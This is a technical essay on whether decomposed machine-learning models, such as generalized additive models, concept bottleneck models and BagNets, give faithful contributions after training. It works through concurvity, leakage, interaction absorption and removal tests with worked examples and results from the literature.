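# Whether Models Built as Sums of Parts Stay Faithful Under Training

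## What it means for a model to decompose by construction

A machine-learning model that prices houses, sorts photographs or predicts the next word turns its input into one or more scores. In a classifier there is a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. In most modern networks a score comes out of millions of interlocking multiplications, and nobody can point to the share of it that came from one corner of the photograph. Some models have a different design. Their score is a sum,

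f(x) = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ,

and each term comes from a component with a recognisable subject: a column in a table, a patch of an image, a bird's wing, a named concept such as "sports". Such a component is a part of the model, and the number it adds is its contribution. The design is a decomposition by construction, because the model reaches its score by adding up the contributions and no later method has to split it.

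Linear regression is the oldest example. Suppose a model values a house at €2,000 per square metre plus €15,000 per bathroom. A house of 100 square metres with two bathrooms comes to €230,000, of which floor area contributes €200,000 and bathrooms €30,000. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can interpret such a model: its inputs are actual measurements, each coefficient gives the size and sign of a feature's effect, and the effects are added, so each can be read separately. Designers of decomposed neural networks want these properties along with a neural network's accuracy.

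The usual alternative is to train an unconstrained network and explain it afterwards, for instance by fitting a simpler model to its outputs or highlighting the pixels it is most sensitive to. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against doing this in courts and hospitals. An explanation that matched the network everywhere would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A model with a restricted form, such as an additive one, provides an explanation that is faithful to what it computes.

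Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against assuming that last step, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified. Attention weights had set a precedent. Researchers had treated these numbers, which set how heavily a language network draws on each word, as built-in explanations, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

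### Why an exact sum proves so little

Any function f, even an opaque network, can be split into n parts defined by gᵢ(x) = f(x)/n. The parts add up to f(x) exactly for every input, but they are useless. For the house above, this split assigns €115,000 each to floor area and bathrooms. Adding a third bathroom raises the contribution of floor area by €7,500, although the floor area has not changed.

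Training can produce a model whose parts add up to the right prediction but misstate what each feature contributes. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a neural network reads a whole row of data and outputs one weight per feature, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the features. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the true weights of 1 and 3 give 2 + 12 = 14, but weights of 7 and 0 also give 14. Both pairs have the same prediction error, so minimising that error does not favour the true weights. The original design also penalises the total size of the weights to keep explanations short, and Hammer and colleagues point out that this makes the problem worse. In this example, weights of 0 and 3.5 also give 14, and the penalty favours them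 over the true weights because they total 3.5 instead of 4.

They then trained such a network on artificial data with known effects. At one data point the true effects of the two features were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009, so anyone reading the weights would conclude that neither feature mattered. Yet the network's test error was 0.0115, close to the 0.0100 that the true function would have scored.

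In both examples every part may depend on the whole input. Restrict each one to its own input and the sum becomes

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

If x₁ changes to x₁′ and the other inputs stay fixed, the score changes by g₁(x₁′) − g₁(x₁), whatever the values of those other inputs. The contribution is therefore a claim about the model's behavior that someone can test and find false. Without such a restriction, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede about their own starting point, a sum with input-dependent coefficients is no more interpretable than any deep network. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) say in *Keeping Parts Honest* that the exactness of the sum in their image classifier is not enough, because it "would hold for any linear head", meaning a last layer that only multiplies and adds. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable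 Neural Networks* that, across the whole family of such models, a separate structure for contributions does not make them meaningful, since their values can still encode accidental correlations or interactions among features.

### What happens after the addition

Restricting what each part sees is not enough to make a model decompose if the model then applies a flexible function to the sum of the parts. Suppose one part sees only a digit a and contributes 10a, while another sees only a digit b and contributes b. For 4 and 7, the sum is 47. A small neural network applied to the sum can recover both digits and compute any function of them, such as their product or whether they match. If it computes the product, raising a by one adds 7 to the output when b is 7 and nothing when b is 0, so no single number is the contribution of a.

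A linear readout cannot compute the product, because it has the form w(10a + b) + c, and raising a by one always adds 10w, whatever b is. The fixed curve that turns a logit into a probability does not harm the decomposition either, because a reader can inspect the contributions before the curve is applied.

The trick with the digits is a case of a general theorem. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that every function of a set can be computed by processing each element separately, adding the results, and applying one more function to the sum, provided that the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, give a code that makes this work. Element number k contributes 4 to the power −k, so the total, written in base 4, has a 1 in the kth place after the point if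 element k is present.

They also found that when the inputs are continuous and the functions must be continuous too, as in a neural network, the sum needs at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With fewer, it cannot represent even the maximum of the inputs. This requirement restricts networks only modestly, since they routinely add vectors with hundreds of entries. A design with a flexible stage after its sum therefore needs a separate argument for why its contributions mean anything.

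### Isolation, leakage and identifiability

A decomposed model can go wrong in ways that are easy to confuse, and an analogy with an estate agent helps to distinguish them. The agent values houses by collecting reports from inspectors and adding them up at fixed prices.

Isolation means that a part depends only on its own input. One inspector is supposed to look in the kitchen and report whether it has a gas cooker, but reads the gas meter outside instead, which in this town always gives the right answer. The report is only a yes or no about the cooker, and the price of a cooker is fixed. Isolation still fails, because if the owner puts in an electric cooker and leaves the meter running, the report stays at yes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) describe this failure in a detector for "Red Fruit" that responds to the fruit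 bowl. They found it even in data that offered no useful shortcut, so they treat it as a separate problem from spurious correlation.

Leakage is information that a part carries but that does not belong to its input or to the meaning of its label. Suppose a second inspector looks only at the kitchen and scores its condition from 0 to 10. Expensive taps suggest a rich street, so the inspector adds 0.3, and the valuation now counts the street as part of the kitchen's condition. Soft concepts, predictions that a model passes on as real numbers, are vulnerable to this because a score with decimals has room for the extra information that a yes or no lacks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" part that also encodes gender, so its label is incomplete even though its contribution is numerically right.

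A model's parts are identifiable when the data determine how the score divides among them. Suppose every house in town has exactly 20 square metres per room. One agent charges €40,000 per room and nothing for area, while another charges €2,000 per square metre and nothing for rooms. They will agree on the price of every house. Both use accurate measurements, and no sale in town can be used to distinguish between their methods. Statisticians call the general version of this problem concurvity, in which a combination of other features' curves can replace one feature's curve.

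The trouble gets worse when a model also has terms for pairs of features. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives four additive models of two yes-or-no variables that have identical outputs but contradictory interpretations. This can happen because, with yes as 1 and no as 0, "both are true" equals x₁ + x₂ minus "at least one is true". The first form attributes the whole effect to the pair, while the second gives each variable a full effect of its own and adds a pair term that offsets part of it. The paper resolves the ambiguity with a convention that assigns to the pair only what the single variables cannot account for. The result depends on how often each combination of values occurs, so computing it requires an estimate of the data's distribution as well as the model.

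### The removal test

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. They regard giving a judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. They also expect that explanations in general can't be perfectly faithful, and ask researchers to measure how faithful they are.

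The basic test removes or replaces a part, runs the model again, and compares the change in the output with the contribution that the model reported. Madsen and colleagues turn this test into a definition with two conditions. The change predicted from the contributions alone must match the observed change within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included such removals. The second condition is needed because a network trained without grey rectangles in its photographs may react to the rectangle itself, in which case the test measures that reaction instead of the effect of removing the part. To guard against this, Tomczyk and colleagues repeat their removals with the average colour, a blurred copy and noise.

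The result depends largely on what the tester removes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set a part's coefficient to zero, which avoids the need for the artificial images. But removing a term from a sum always lowers the score by exactly that term, so even the useless equal-shares split passes perfectly. The test can fail only if the tester changes the part's input and lets the model recompute everything. Removing both bathrooms from the €230,000 house this way lowers the valuation by €30,000, whereas the equal-shares split had assigned them €115,000. The tester should also check the other contributions at the same time, since none of them should change in an isolated design.

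Even the better version of the test mainly checks isolation. The "sports" part with gender inside it can pass, because its number predicts the effect of changing it and only its name is wrong. Both estate agents also pass, because one responds to rooms and the other to area.

### Where the pressure comes from

Training adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, a number that measures its errors on the task. Optimization pressure is the push towards whatever lowers the loss, including uses of a part that its designer never intended. It takes a few concrete forms.

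Joint training is the best understood. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the final label from those concepts. Its builder can train the two stages independently, so that the concept stage never receives any signal about the label. Or the builder can train them together on

λ × (concept loss) + (task loss),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Under this sum, errors on the label flow back into the concept stage. Outputs of 0.80 and 0.95 both amount to "yes, the concept is present", and the concept loss charges little for the difference between them. If the difference helps with the label, the task loss rewards it. The smaller λ is, the cheaper the signal, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network with labels painted on. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, add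 that concept accuracy typically stays high while this goes on, so the routine check on the concepts does not expose it.

A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw on every other, so within a few layers the patch over a bird's beak can carry evidence from the rest of the picture. Further training makes use of this. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much of the evidence credited to each part changed when they removed all the other parts. The change was 8.2% with the network frozen and 20.4% after fine-tuning with the connections among patches left open. The open version reached 92.6% accuracy on bird species and the isolated version 91.9%, so an advantage of 0.7 points was enough for training to bring in the extra information.

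There is less evidence on longer training. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) follows a network for graph-shaped data through training and tracks concept completeness, a score for how well the answer can be predicted from a layer's concepts alone. The score rose for about 1,500 passes through the data, then collapsed in one layer while accuracy kept improving. Because the other layers held steady and the result comes from a single small dataset, it suggests a risk but doesn't establish a general rule.

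The last form arises when the task requires information that the parts do not have. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the example of recognising reptiles. If "scales" is missing from the list of concepts, a model confined to the list may fail to recognise them, and it can reach high accuracy only through leakage. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts leave out. Training can teach the model to encode information about the spread in the value for grade. A clinician who corrects a wrong grade then overwrites that information too, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

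## Additive models with one function per feature

The simplest way to guarantee isolation is to give every feature a function of its own. A generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, has the form

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and g is a fixed curve such as the one that converts a probability into a logit. Linear regression is the case in which every f is a straight line. With free curves, a patient's risk can stay flat until the age of 60 and climb steeply afterwards, and a doctor can see this by plotting one function.

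Hastie and Tibshirani fitted smooth curves by backfitting, which adjusts one function at a time to the errors left by the others. Later versions built the functions from small decision trees. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each feature a small neural network and trained all the networks together. On intensive-care records, their model predicted deaths about as well as an unrestricted network, scoring 0.830 against 0.832 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The restriction reduced accuracy more on California house prices, where the typical error was $56,200, compared with $49,200 for the unrestricted network and $72,800 for linear regression.

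The small networks have no connections to one another, so changing x₂ cannot alter f₁(x₁) when the model runs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the plotted functions are "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. But the functions are trained together on one loss, so each is fitted to the errors that the others leave. A function can therefore learn x₂'s effect, or cancel it, even if x₂ is not its input.

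### Contributions that cancel

Suppose x₂ equals x₁ in every row of the training data, and the true rule is y = x₁. The models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ all fit the data perfectly. Their predictions differ only on rows where x₁ and x₂ differ.

| Model | Contributions at x₁ = x₂ = 3 | Contributions at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| x₂ | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 15 − 12 = 3 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

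Every model of the form (1 + c)x₁ − cx₂ fits the data with the same training loss. The last row of the table is the most misleading because its plots show two strong, opposing effects where the data contain one moderate effect.

The usual penalties on large weights help only a little. Penalising the squares of the weights selects 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which adds a fourth answer by predicting 1 at the test point. Penalising their absolute sizes rules out the weights 5 and −4, but gives x₁, x₂ and every mixture of the two the same penalty.

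Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, trained neural additive models on almost exactly this problem. The models used only x₁ when the two features were drawn independently, but used both when the features were identical. The same thing happened on real data. Across 60 training runs on the California data that differed only in their random starting weights, the contributions of a district's population and its number of households were strongly negatively correlated and largely cancelled each other out. Siems and colleagues warn that nobody may notice this in a table with many columns unless they measure it.

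The underlying condition is concurvity. Siems and colleagues define it for a given set of observations and a given class of permitted functions. Concurvity is present if there are a constant c₀ and permitted functions g₁, …, gₚ, not all zero on the data, such that

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every observation. Adding any multiple of this combination to a fitted model leaves all its predictions on the data unchanged. In the example the combination is x₁ − x₂, and adding it four times turns the model x₁ into 5x₁ − 4x₂. Constants satisfy the equation trivially, because raising one function by 1 and lowering another by 1 changes nothing. Agarwal and colleagues remove that freedom by shifting each function so that it averages zero over the training data. The shift has no effect on the more serious cases.

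Ordinary correlations between features can miss concurvity, because concurvity is defined in terms of functions of the features. If x₁ is spread symmetrically around zero and x₂ = |x₁|, the two have zero correlation, yet |x₁| − x₂ = 0 in every row. A richer class of functions contains more combinations that cancel like this, so replacing smooth curves with neural networks makes the problem worse, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out.

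### A penalty on correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues proposed a remedy that works with any additive model trained by gradient descent. They add λR to the training loss, where R is the average, over all pairs of features, of the absolute correlation between their contributions:

R = average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs i < j.

If no two contributions are correlated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. A combination that always adds up to a constant has zero variance, so each of its terms must also be constant, which rules out concurvity. The lack of correlation also prevents large contributions from nearly cancelling out, because no single contribution can vary more than the score does. By contrast, in 5x₁ − 4x₂ with x₁ and x₂ always equal, the two contributions have 25 and 16 times the variance of the score.

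On the California data, the penalty cut R from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. At the penalty strength Siems and colleagues chose for closer study, the average test error over 60 runs rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. The contributions of households and population became small, and the function for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed. The loss of accuracy, which Siems and colleagues consider modest, is nearly as large as the gap between the additive and the unrestricted network in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison.

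When features were identical, the penalty pushed each model towards using one of them, chosen by chance. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models used the truly predictive feature more often. On the California data, the importance of correlated features such as latitude and longitude fell into two clusters across the runs, which is consistent with models from different runs relying on different members of a pair. The penalty makes each model easier to read, but two penalised models can still explain the same prices differently.

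Zhang and colleagues use an artificial dataset of seven features to show how hard the choice can be. The target is 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) plus noise, and x₅ is itself x₃² plus a little noise, so x₃⁶ can stand in for x₅³. A model restricted to features 1, 5 and 6 had a test error of 0.528. Swapping feature 5 for feature 3 gave 0.539, and using all seven gave 0.521. The noise makes an error of about 0.5 unavoidable, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the true explanation. But when Siems and colleagues applied the penalty to the same dataset, it ranked features 1, 5 and 6 above the rest, which the unpenalised models failed to do.

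Contributions can be uncorrelated and still entangled. Take y = x₁ = x₂ once more, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The functions

f₁(x₁) = x₁/2 + |x₁| and f₂(x₂) = x₂/2 − |x₂|

add up to the right answer on every row and have a correlation of exactly zero. The penalty is fully satisfied, although the |x| terms do nothing except cancel. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in trained models. As they strengthened the penalty, the functions became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way. They suggest penalising a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships.

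### Interactions absorbed by a single function

An additive model has no term for an effect that depends on two features jointly, but training can put such an effect into a single feature's function. Suppose the truth is y = x₁x₂ and the two features are again equal throughout the data. Then f₁(x₁) = x₁² with f₂(x₂) = 0 fits perfectly. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the true value is 6, but this model predicts 4. If training had put the square in f₂ instead, the model would predict 9. Isolation holds in both models, but the curve labelled as one feature's effect is misleading because it contains the joint effect of both.

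The features need not be equal for this to happen. *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (2015) works through the case in which one feature depends linearly on the other. If x₂ = wx₁ + e, where e is noise, then

x₁x₂ = wx₁² + x₁e,

and the first term is a function of x₁ alone. An analyst who fits curves without an interaction term may report a quadratic effect that is absent from the process. The mistake also runs the other way. If the true effect is quadratic but the analyst allows only a straight line and an interaction, the interaction can come out as statistically significant.

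An additive model that is missing a term can still do very well in testing. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) distinguishes exact absorption, where no data from the same range of inputs can reveal the missing term, from partial absorption, the realistic case. With partial absorption, the simpler model predicts well on inputs like those in training but fails when the mix of inputs changes. Reweighted data is therefore a better test than an ordinary held-out sample, which has the same dependence between features as the training set.

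In Agarwal and colleagues' model of house prices, the function for longitude has sharp jumps around San Francisco. Redding, an inland city about 300 kilometres to the north, lies at almost the same longitude, so the model gives a house there almost the same longitude contribution. Only the functions for latitude and the remaining features can offset it. The effect of being in San Francisco on price depends on latitude and longitude together, but the model has to represent it as the sum of a separate function for each.

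### Measuring interactions, and whether separate fits agree

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, approaches additivity from the opposite direction. Instead of forbidding interactions, Di Cecco starts with an ordinary network and measures how much interaction it contains. The method takes two rows of data, x and x̃, and swaps feature i between them to make two new rows, x′ and x̃′. It then computes

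Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x′) − f(x̃′) + f(x̃).

For f = x₁x₂, swapping the first feature between the rows (2, 3) and (4, 5) gives (4, 3) and (2, 5), so Q = 6 − 12 − 10 + 20 = 4. For any additive function, Q is zero because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Di Cecco also proves the converse, that a function is additive if Q is zero for every feature and every pair of rows, with all combinations of feature values allowed. The mixed derivative, a more obvious test, fails for many networks because they consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and on each piece the derivative is zero even when the network has strong interactions.

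Adding λ times the average of Q² to the training loss pushes the network towards additivity. On the California data, λ = 0.1 removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interaction was unnecessary, and the accuracy depended on the small remainder. When Di Cecco used an automatic search to choose λ by accuracy, the result for the California data was about 0.06. At that value, interactions returned and restored most of the unrestricted network's accuracy. Anyone who wants additivity therefore has to make it a requirement before tuning for accuracy.

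The best exactly additive model beat the unrestricted network on three of six datasets, all three much smaller than the California set. On one of them, about the strength of concrete, it halved the error. There the interactions that the unrestricted network had learned were mostly overfitting.

Di Cecco also tested whether different ways of fitting an additive model produce the same functions. The comparison included a neural additive model, backfitting with small networks, a shared network read one feature at a time, and an ensemble of decision trees that each split on a single feature. The curves for median income matched over the whole range. The curves for house age, latitude and longitude matched wherever data were plentiful and differed mostly in the sparse tails. Di Cecco takes this as evidence that the data determine one best additive function, which all the methods find.

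That conclusion is too strong for features that move together, as Di Cecco partly acknowledges. Average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data determine the sum of their two functions much better than either function alone. Methods may divide that sum the same way because they all favour smooth curves. The three neural methods ended with errors between 0.376 and 0.388, while the trees, which are also exactly additive, reached 0.338. The neural methods therefore agreed with each other without having found the best additive function.

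Di Cecco suggests as a rule of thumb that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not finished converging. This rule fails under concurvity. For example, the models x₁ and x₂ have both converged perfectly, but they disagree everywhere except at zero.

### When one term is a large network

Some additive models combine a few simple features with a whole neural network. A medical model might add a function of age and sex to the output of a network that reads a brain scan:

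E[y] = β + f_X(scan) + f_Z(age, sex).

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the two functions are not identifiable if some non-trivial function of the scan, g_X, equals some function of the covariates, g_Z. Subtracting λg_X from the first function and adding λg_Z to the second leaves the expected outcome unchanged for every λ, so no amount of data can determine how to divide the outcome between them. Since age shows in a brain scan, the condition holds at least approximately.

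A large network can also create the condition by memorising. If its last layer has more features than there are training examples, and those features are varied enough to fit any set of values, then some weighting of them reproduces every patient's recorded age exactly on the training set. The loss can settle while the division between scan and covariates remains arbitrary. In simulations with a network of about 21,000 parameters, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that training everything together approached the true effect of the image only with large samples.

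Leaving the covariates out makes matters worse. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the fitted image function then equals the true one plus the average covariate effect among people with such scans:

fitted f_X = true f_X + E[f_Z | scan].

They tested this on scans from the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, after resampling the training data so that age predicted the label. On test data balanced for age, the accuracy score of a network trained on scans alone fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62, because the part of its prediction attributed to the image included an effect of age. Refitting only the last layer, with age included and on patients not used to train the network, recovered most of the drop.

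The formula also explains why training each function separately does not help. Di Cecco tried this on the California data, fitting one network per feature directly to the prices and then adding their weighted outputs. The error was 0.499, barely better than linear regression. Each network had learned everything its feature predicts, including what it predicts through its correlation with the other features, so the sum counted the shared part several times.

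Pfeuffer and colleagues object to decorrelating the terms, as the penalty of Siems and colleagues does. If ageing changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of disease, then the brain's true contribution ought to be correlated with age, and forcing the correlation to zero removes a real effect. The same objection applies to post hoc orthogonalization. *LiD-GLM* (2026) uses this method in a model that adds a neural term to a linear one, where the neural term can absorb or cancel the linear effects. After training, the method finds the portion of the neural term that a linear function could express and moves it into the linear coefficients. This gives a definite answer under concurvity, but Pfeuffer and colleagues show that in their setting the answer is what the scan adds beyond the covariates rather than the scan's full effect.

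### Main effects and interaction terms

Designers often add functions for selected pairs of features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), to recover the lost accuracy. A price function for latitude and longitude together can then represent San Francisco directly. But pair functions also bring back the ambiguity between interactions and main effects, which are the effects of single features.

Lengerich and colleagues resolve it with a convention from a decomposition called functional ANOVA. The convention requires every pair function to average zero along each of its features, with the averages weighted by how common each combination of values is. Their algorithm, called purification, treats the pair function as a table. It subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the main effect of the corresponding feature. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the averages are zero,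 without ever changing the total.

For two yes-or-no features, the table for the function "both are true" holds a 1 where both are true and 0 elsewhere. If all four combinations are equally common, purification splits this table into a constant of 0.25, a main effect for each feature of +0.25 when it is true and −0.25 when it is false, and an interaction of +0.25 when the features agree and −0.25 when they differ. These four terms add up to 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise.

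The main effect of x₁ depends on the population, even when the model stays the same. If the two features are independent, switching x₁ from no to yes raises the average of "both are true" by the frequency with which x₂ is true. The main effect is therefore 0.9 in a population where x₂ is true 90% of the time and 0.1 in one where x₂ is true 10% of the time.

Purification can make a large difference on real data. In a tree-based model of California property prices, the latitude–longitude term showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean until purification removed this artefact. Lengerich and colleagues also examined a method that fits all the main effects first to keep them out of the interactions. Purification still substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in a model of deaths in intensive care.

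*SCAN* (2026) still applies a version of this convention to neural additive models with interactions among many features, using a reference distribution that treats the features as independent. But the decomposition is unique only if the features are not perfectly dependent. Purification therefore does not work in the example where x₁ always equals x₂, because the data contain no combination of values that would distinguish x₁x₂ from x₁².

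### What an exact description licenses

Defenders of additive models can correctly reply that none of this makes the plots wrong. The model 5x₁ − 4x₂ does predict 10 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and anyone could have foreseen this from its two plots. No such plots exist for an unrestricted network. The plots also have practical value. In a well-known case that Di Cecco recalls, an additive model of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern was an artefact of how hospitals handled these patients, and doctors could see the rule before anyone relied on it.

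The plots let a reader predict how this one fitted model responds when a single input changes. Editing the model requires more care. Agarwal and colleagues note that, because each function averages zero, a user can delete one without biasing the predictions. Deletion does preserve the average prediction, but it can make individual predictions wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, deleting the x₂ function from 5x₁ − 4x₂ leaves 5x₁, which is five times the correct value on every row. Retraining after the deletion can also leave a misleading effect in the model. If the hospital data also recorded inhaler prescriptions, a new model trained without asthma could give prescriptions much of the effect that asthma had.

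A flat curve calls for similar caution. If a model's function for sex is flat, changing the recorded sex alone will not change the score. But the score may still reflect sex, because the functions for correlated features may have absorbed its effect, as the image function absorbed the effect of age in the UK Biobank experiment.

The plots are even weaker evidence about the world, or about what another training run would produce. Zhang and colleagues say that one model with predictable behaviour may be enough for automating a decision, but for learning about the data they recommend showing experts a range of models that fit about equally well. Agarwal and colleagues similarly train several models and draw all their curves on the same plot. Where the curves diverge, the data do not determine the feature's effect. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because runs of one method share its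 biases. With a small penalty on squared weights, every run on the data with x₁ = x₂ would end close to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and all the plots would attribute half the effect to a feature that has none.

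## BagNets and the summing of evidence from small patches

An additive model needs columns with fixed meanings, and a photograph has none. The pixel in row 50, column 80 may show a fish's eye in one picture and water in the next, so a separate function for each pixel would have nothing stable to learn. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, used a single function g instead and applied it to every small patch of the image. The score for a class is the average

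f(x) = (g(patch₁) + g(patch₂) + … + g(patchₙ)) / n.

BagNet is named after the bag-of-features classifiers that led image recognition before deep learning. Those classifiers counted how often certain visual fragments occurred in a picture, much as a spam filter counts words, and ignored where they occurred. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best of them placed the correct class among their five highest scores for about 75% of photographs, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

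### How a ResNet becomes a sum

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A 3×3 filter computes each value in a layer from a 3×3 block of the layer below, so a value depends on 5×5 pixels after two such layers and 7×7 after three. A value's receptive field is the region of pixels that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the receptive field at the top is 427 pixels wide, which is wider than a 224-pixel photograph.

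Brendel and Bethge took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which use no information from neighbouring positions. This limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. For each patch, the network produces 2,048 numbers, called features. A linear classifier multiplies them by fixed weights to get one score per class, and averaging a class's scores over all patches gives its logit. The user feeds in the whole image without cutting it into patches. Brendel notes in the code's documentation, *bag of local features models*, that the small receptive fields have the same effect as cutting.

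The patches overlap heavily. If 33-pixel patches start every eight pixels, a 224-pixel photograph contains 24 × 24 = 576 of them, and a pixel away from the border belongs to 16 to 25 patches. A small spot that matters to the class is therefore counted many times. A bright point on the heatmap represents the evidence from a whole patch, not just the pixel at its centre.

The scores form a readable sum because both steps after the features, the classifier and the average, are linear. Write Fᵢd for feature d of patch i and w_d for its weight. Then

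Σ_d w_d × (average over i of Fᵢd) = average over i of (Σ_d w_d Fᵢd).

The left side averages the features and then classifies the result, while the right side classifies each patch and then averages the scores, which are the terms in brackets. In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) used this identity to reorder the original network, which averaged first and needed a separate pass per patch to draw a heatmap. Their version produces the heatmap and the prediction in one pass.

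Changing either step breaks the identity. Suppose a patch with a wheel scores 4 for "bicycle", a patch with a saddle scores 2, and an empty patch scores 0. Under an average, masking the wheel always lowers the score by the same amount. Under a maximum, the picture scores 4, masking the wheel lowers the score to the saddle's 2, and masking the saddle changes nothing. A nonlinear classifier after the average could count the wheel as evidence only when a saddle is present. Brendel and Bethge point out that, because of linearity, five unconnected wheels on an empty background carry more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

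### What small patches could do in 2019

BagNet-17 reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the rise of deep learning in vision. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge also found that the models' logits correlated with those of the widely used VGG-16, at 0.70 for patches of 9 pixels, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. The models ran slowly, at about 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less and so have more positions to process.

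Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within three to four points of the original. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from which patches exceed the threshold for each class, so leakage through the exact scores could account for little of it.

### The additivity test

An isolated sum makes a prediction that an experimenter can check from outside. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to different regions of the image, far enough apart that no patch contains two of them. Then

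f(x) − f(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = [f(x) − f(x + δ₁)] + [f(x) − f(x + δ₂)] + …

If masking the wheel lowers the score by 2 and masking the saddle lowers it by 1, masking both must lower it by 3. This is guaranteed only when the masks are far enough apart that no patch contains parts of both, because g is a nonlinear network inside each patch and two changes within one patch can interact. For two masks, the equation rearranges into f(x) − f(x + δ₁) − f(x + δ₂) + f(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = 0, which has the same pattern of plus and minus signs as Di Cecco's measure of interaction in tables.

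The test needs only the model's scores, so Brendel and Bethge could also run it on networks that aren't built as sums of parts. They divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together, covering about a quarter of the image. They measured the correlation between the change in score when all these squares were replaced together and the sum of the changes when each was replaced separately. In a BagNet, the two are equal by construction. VGG-16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

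Correlation is a lenient test, because a network in which the joint change was always half the sum of the separate changes would still score 1. We would expect such halving when evidence is redundant, as with the two eyes of a cat. The result for VGG-16 therefore shows that the separate changes predict the joint change well across images, but it doesn't justify reading VGG-16's score for one photograph as a sum.

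Two further experiments support the resemblance. In the first, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on pictures that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, which people find very hard to recognise. The second showed that BagNet heatmaps locate the regions that other networks rely on. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 most important squares of 8×8 pixels, about an eighth of the picture. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26 when a BagNet-17 chose the squares, but only to 0.38 when the best of four explanation methods with full access to ResNet-50 chose them.

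### The tench and the fingers

Brendel and Bethge collected the highest-scoring patches for each class to see what the model had learned. For the tench, a large fish, many showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to hold a tench up for the camera, so fingers like these are good evidence of the fish in ImageNet.

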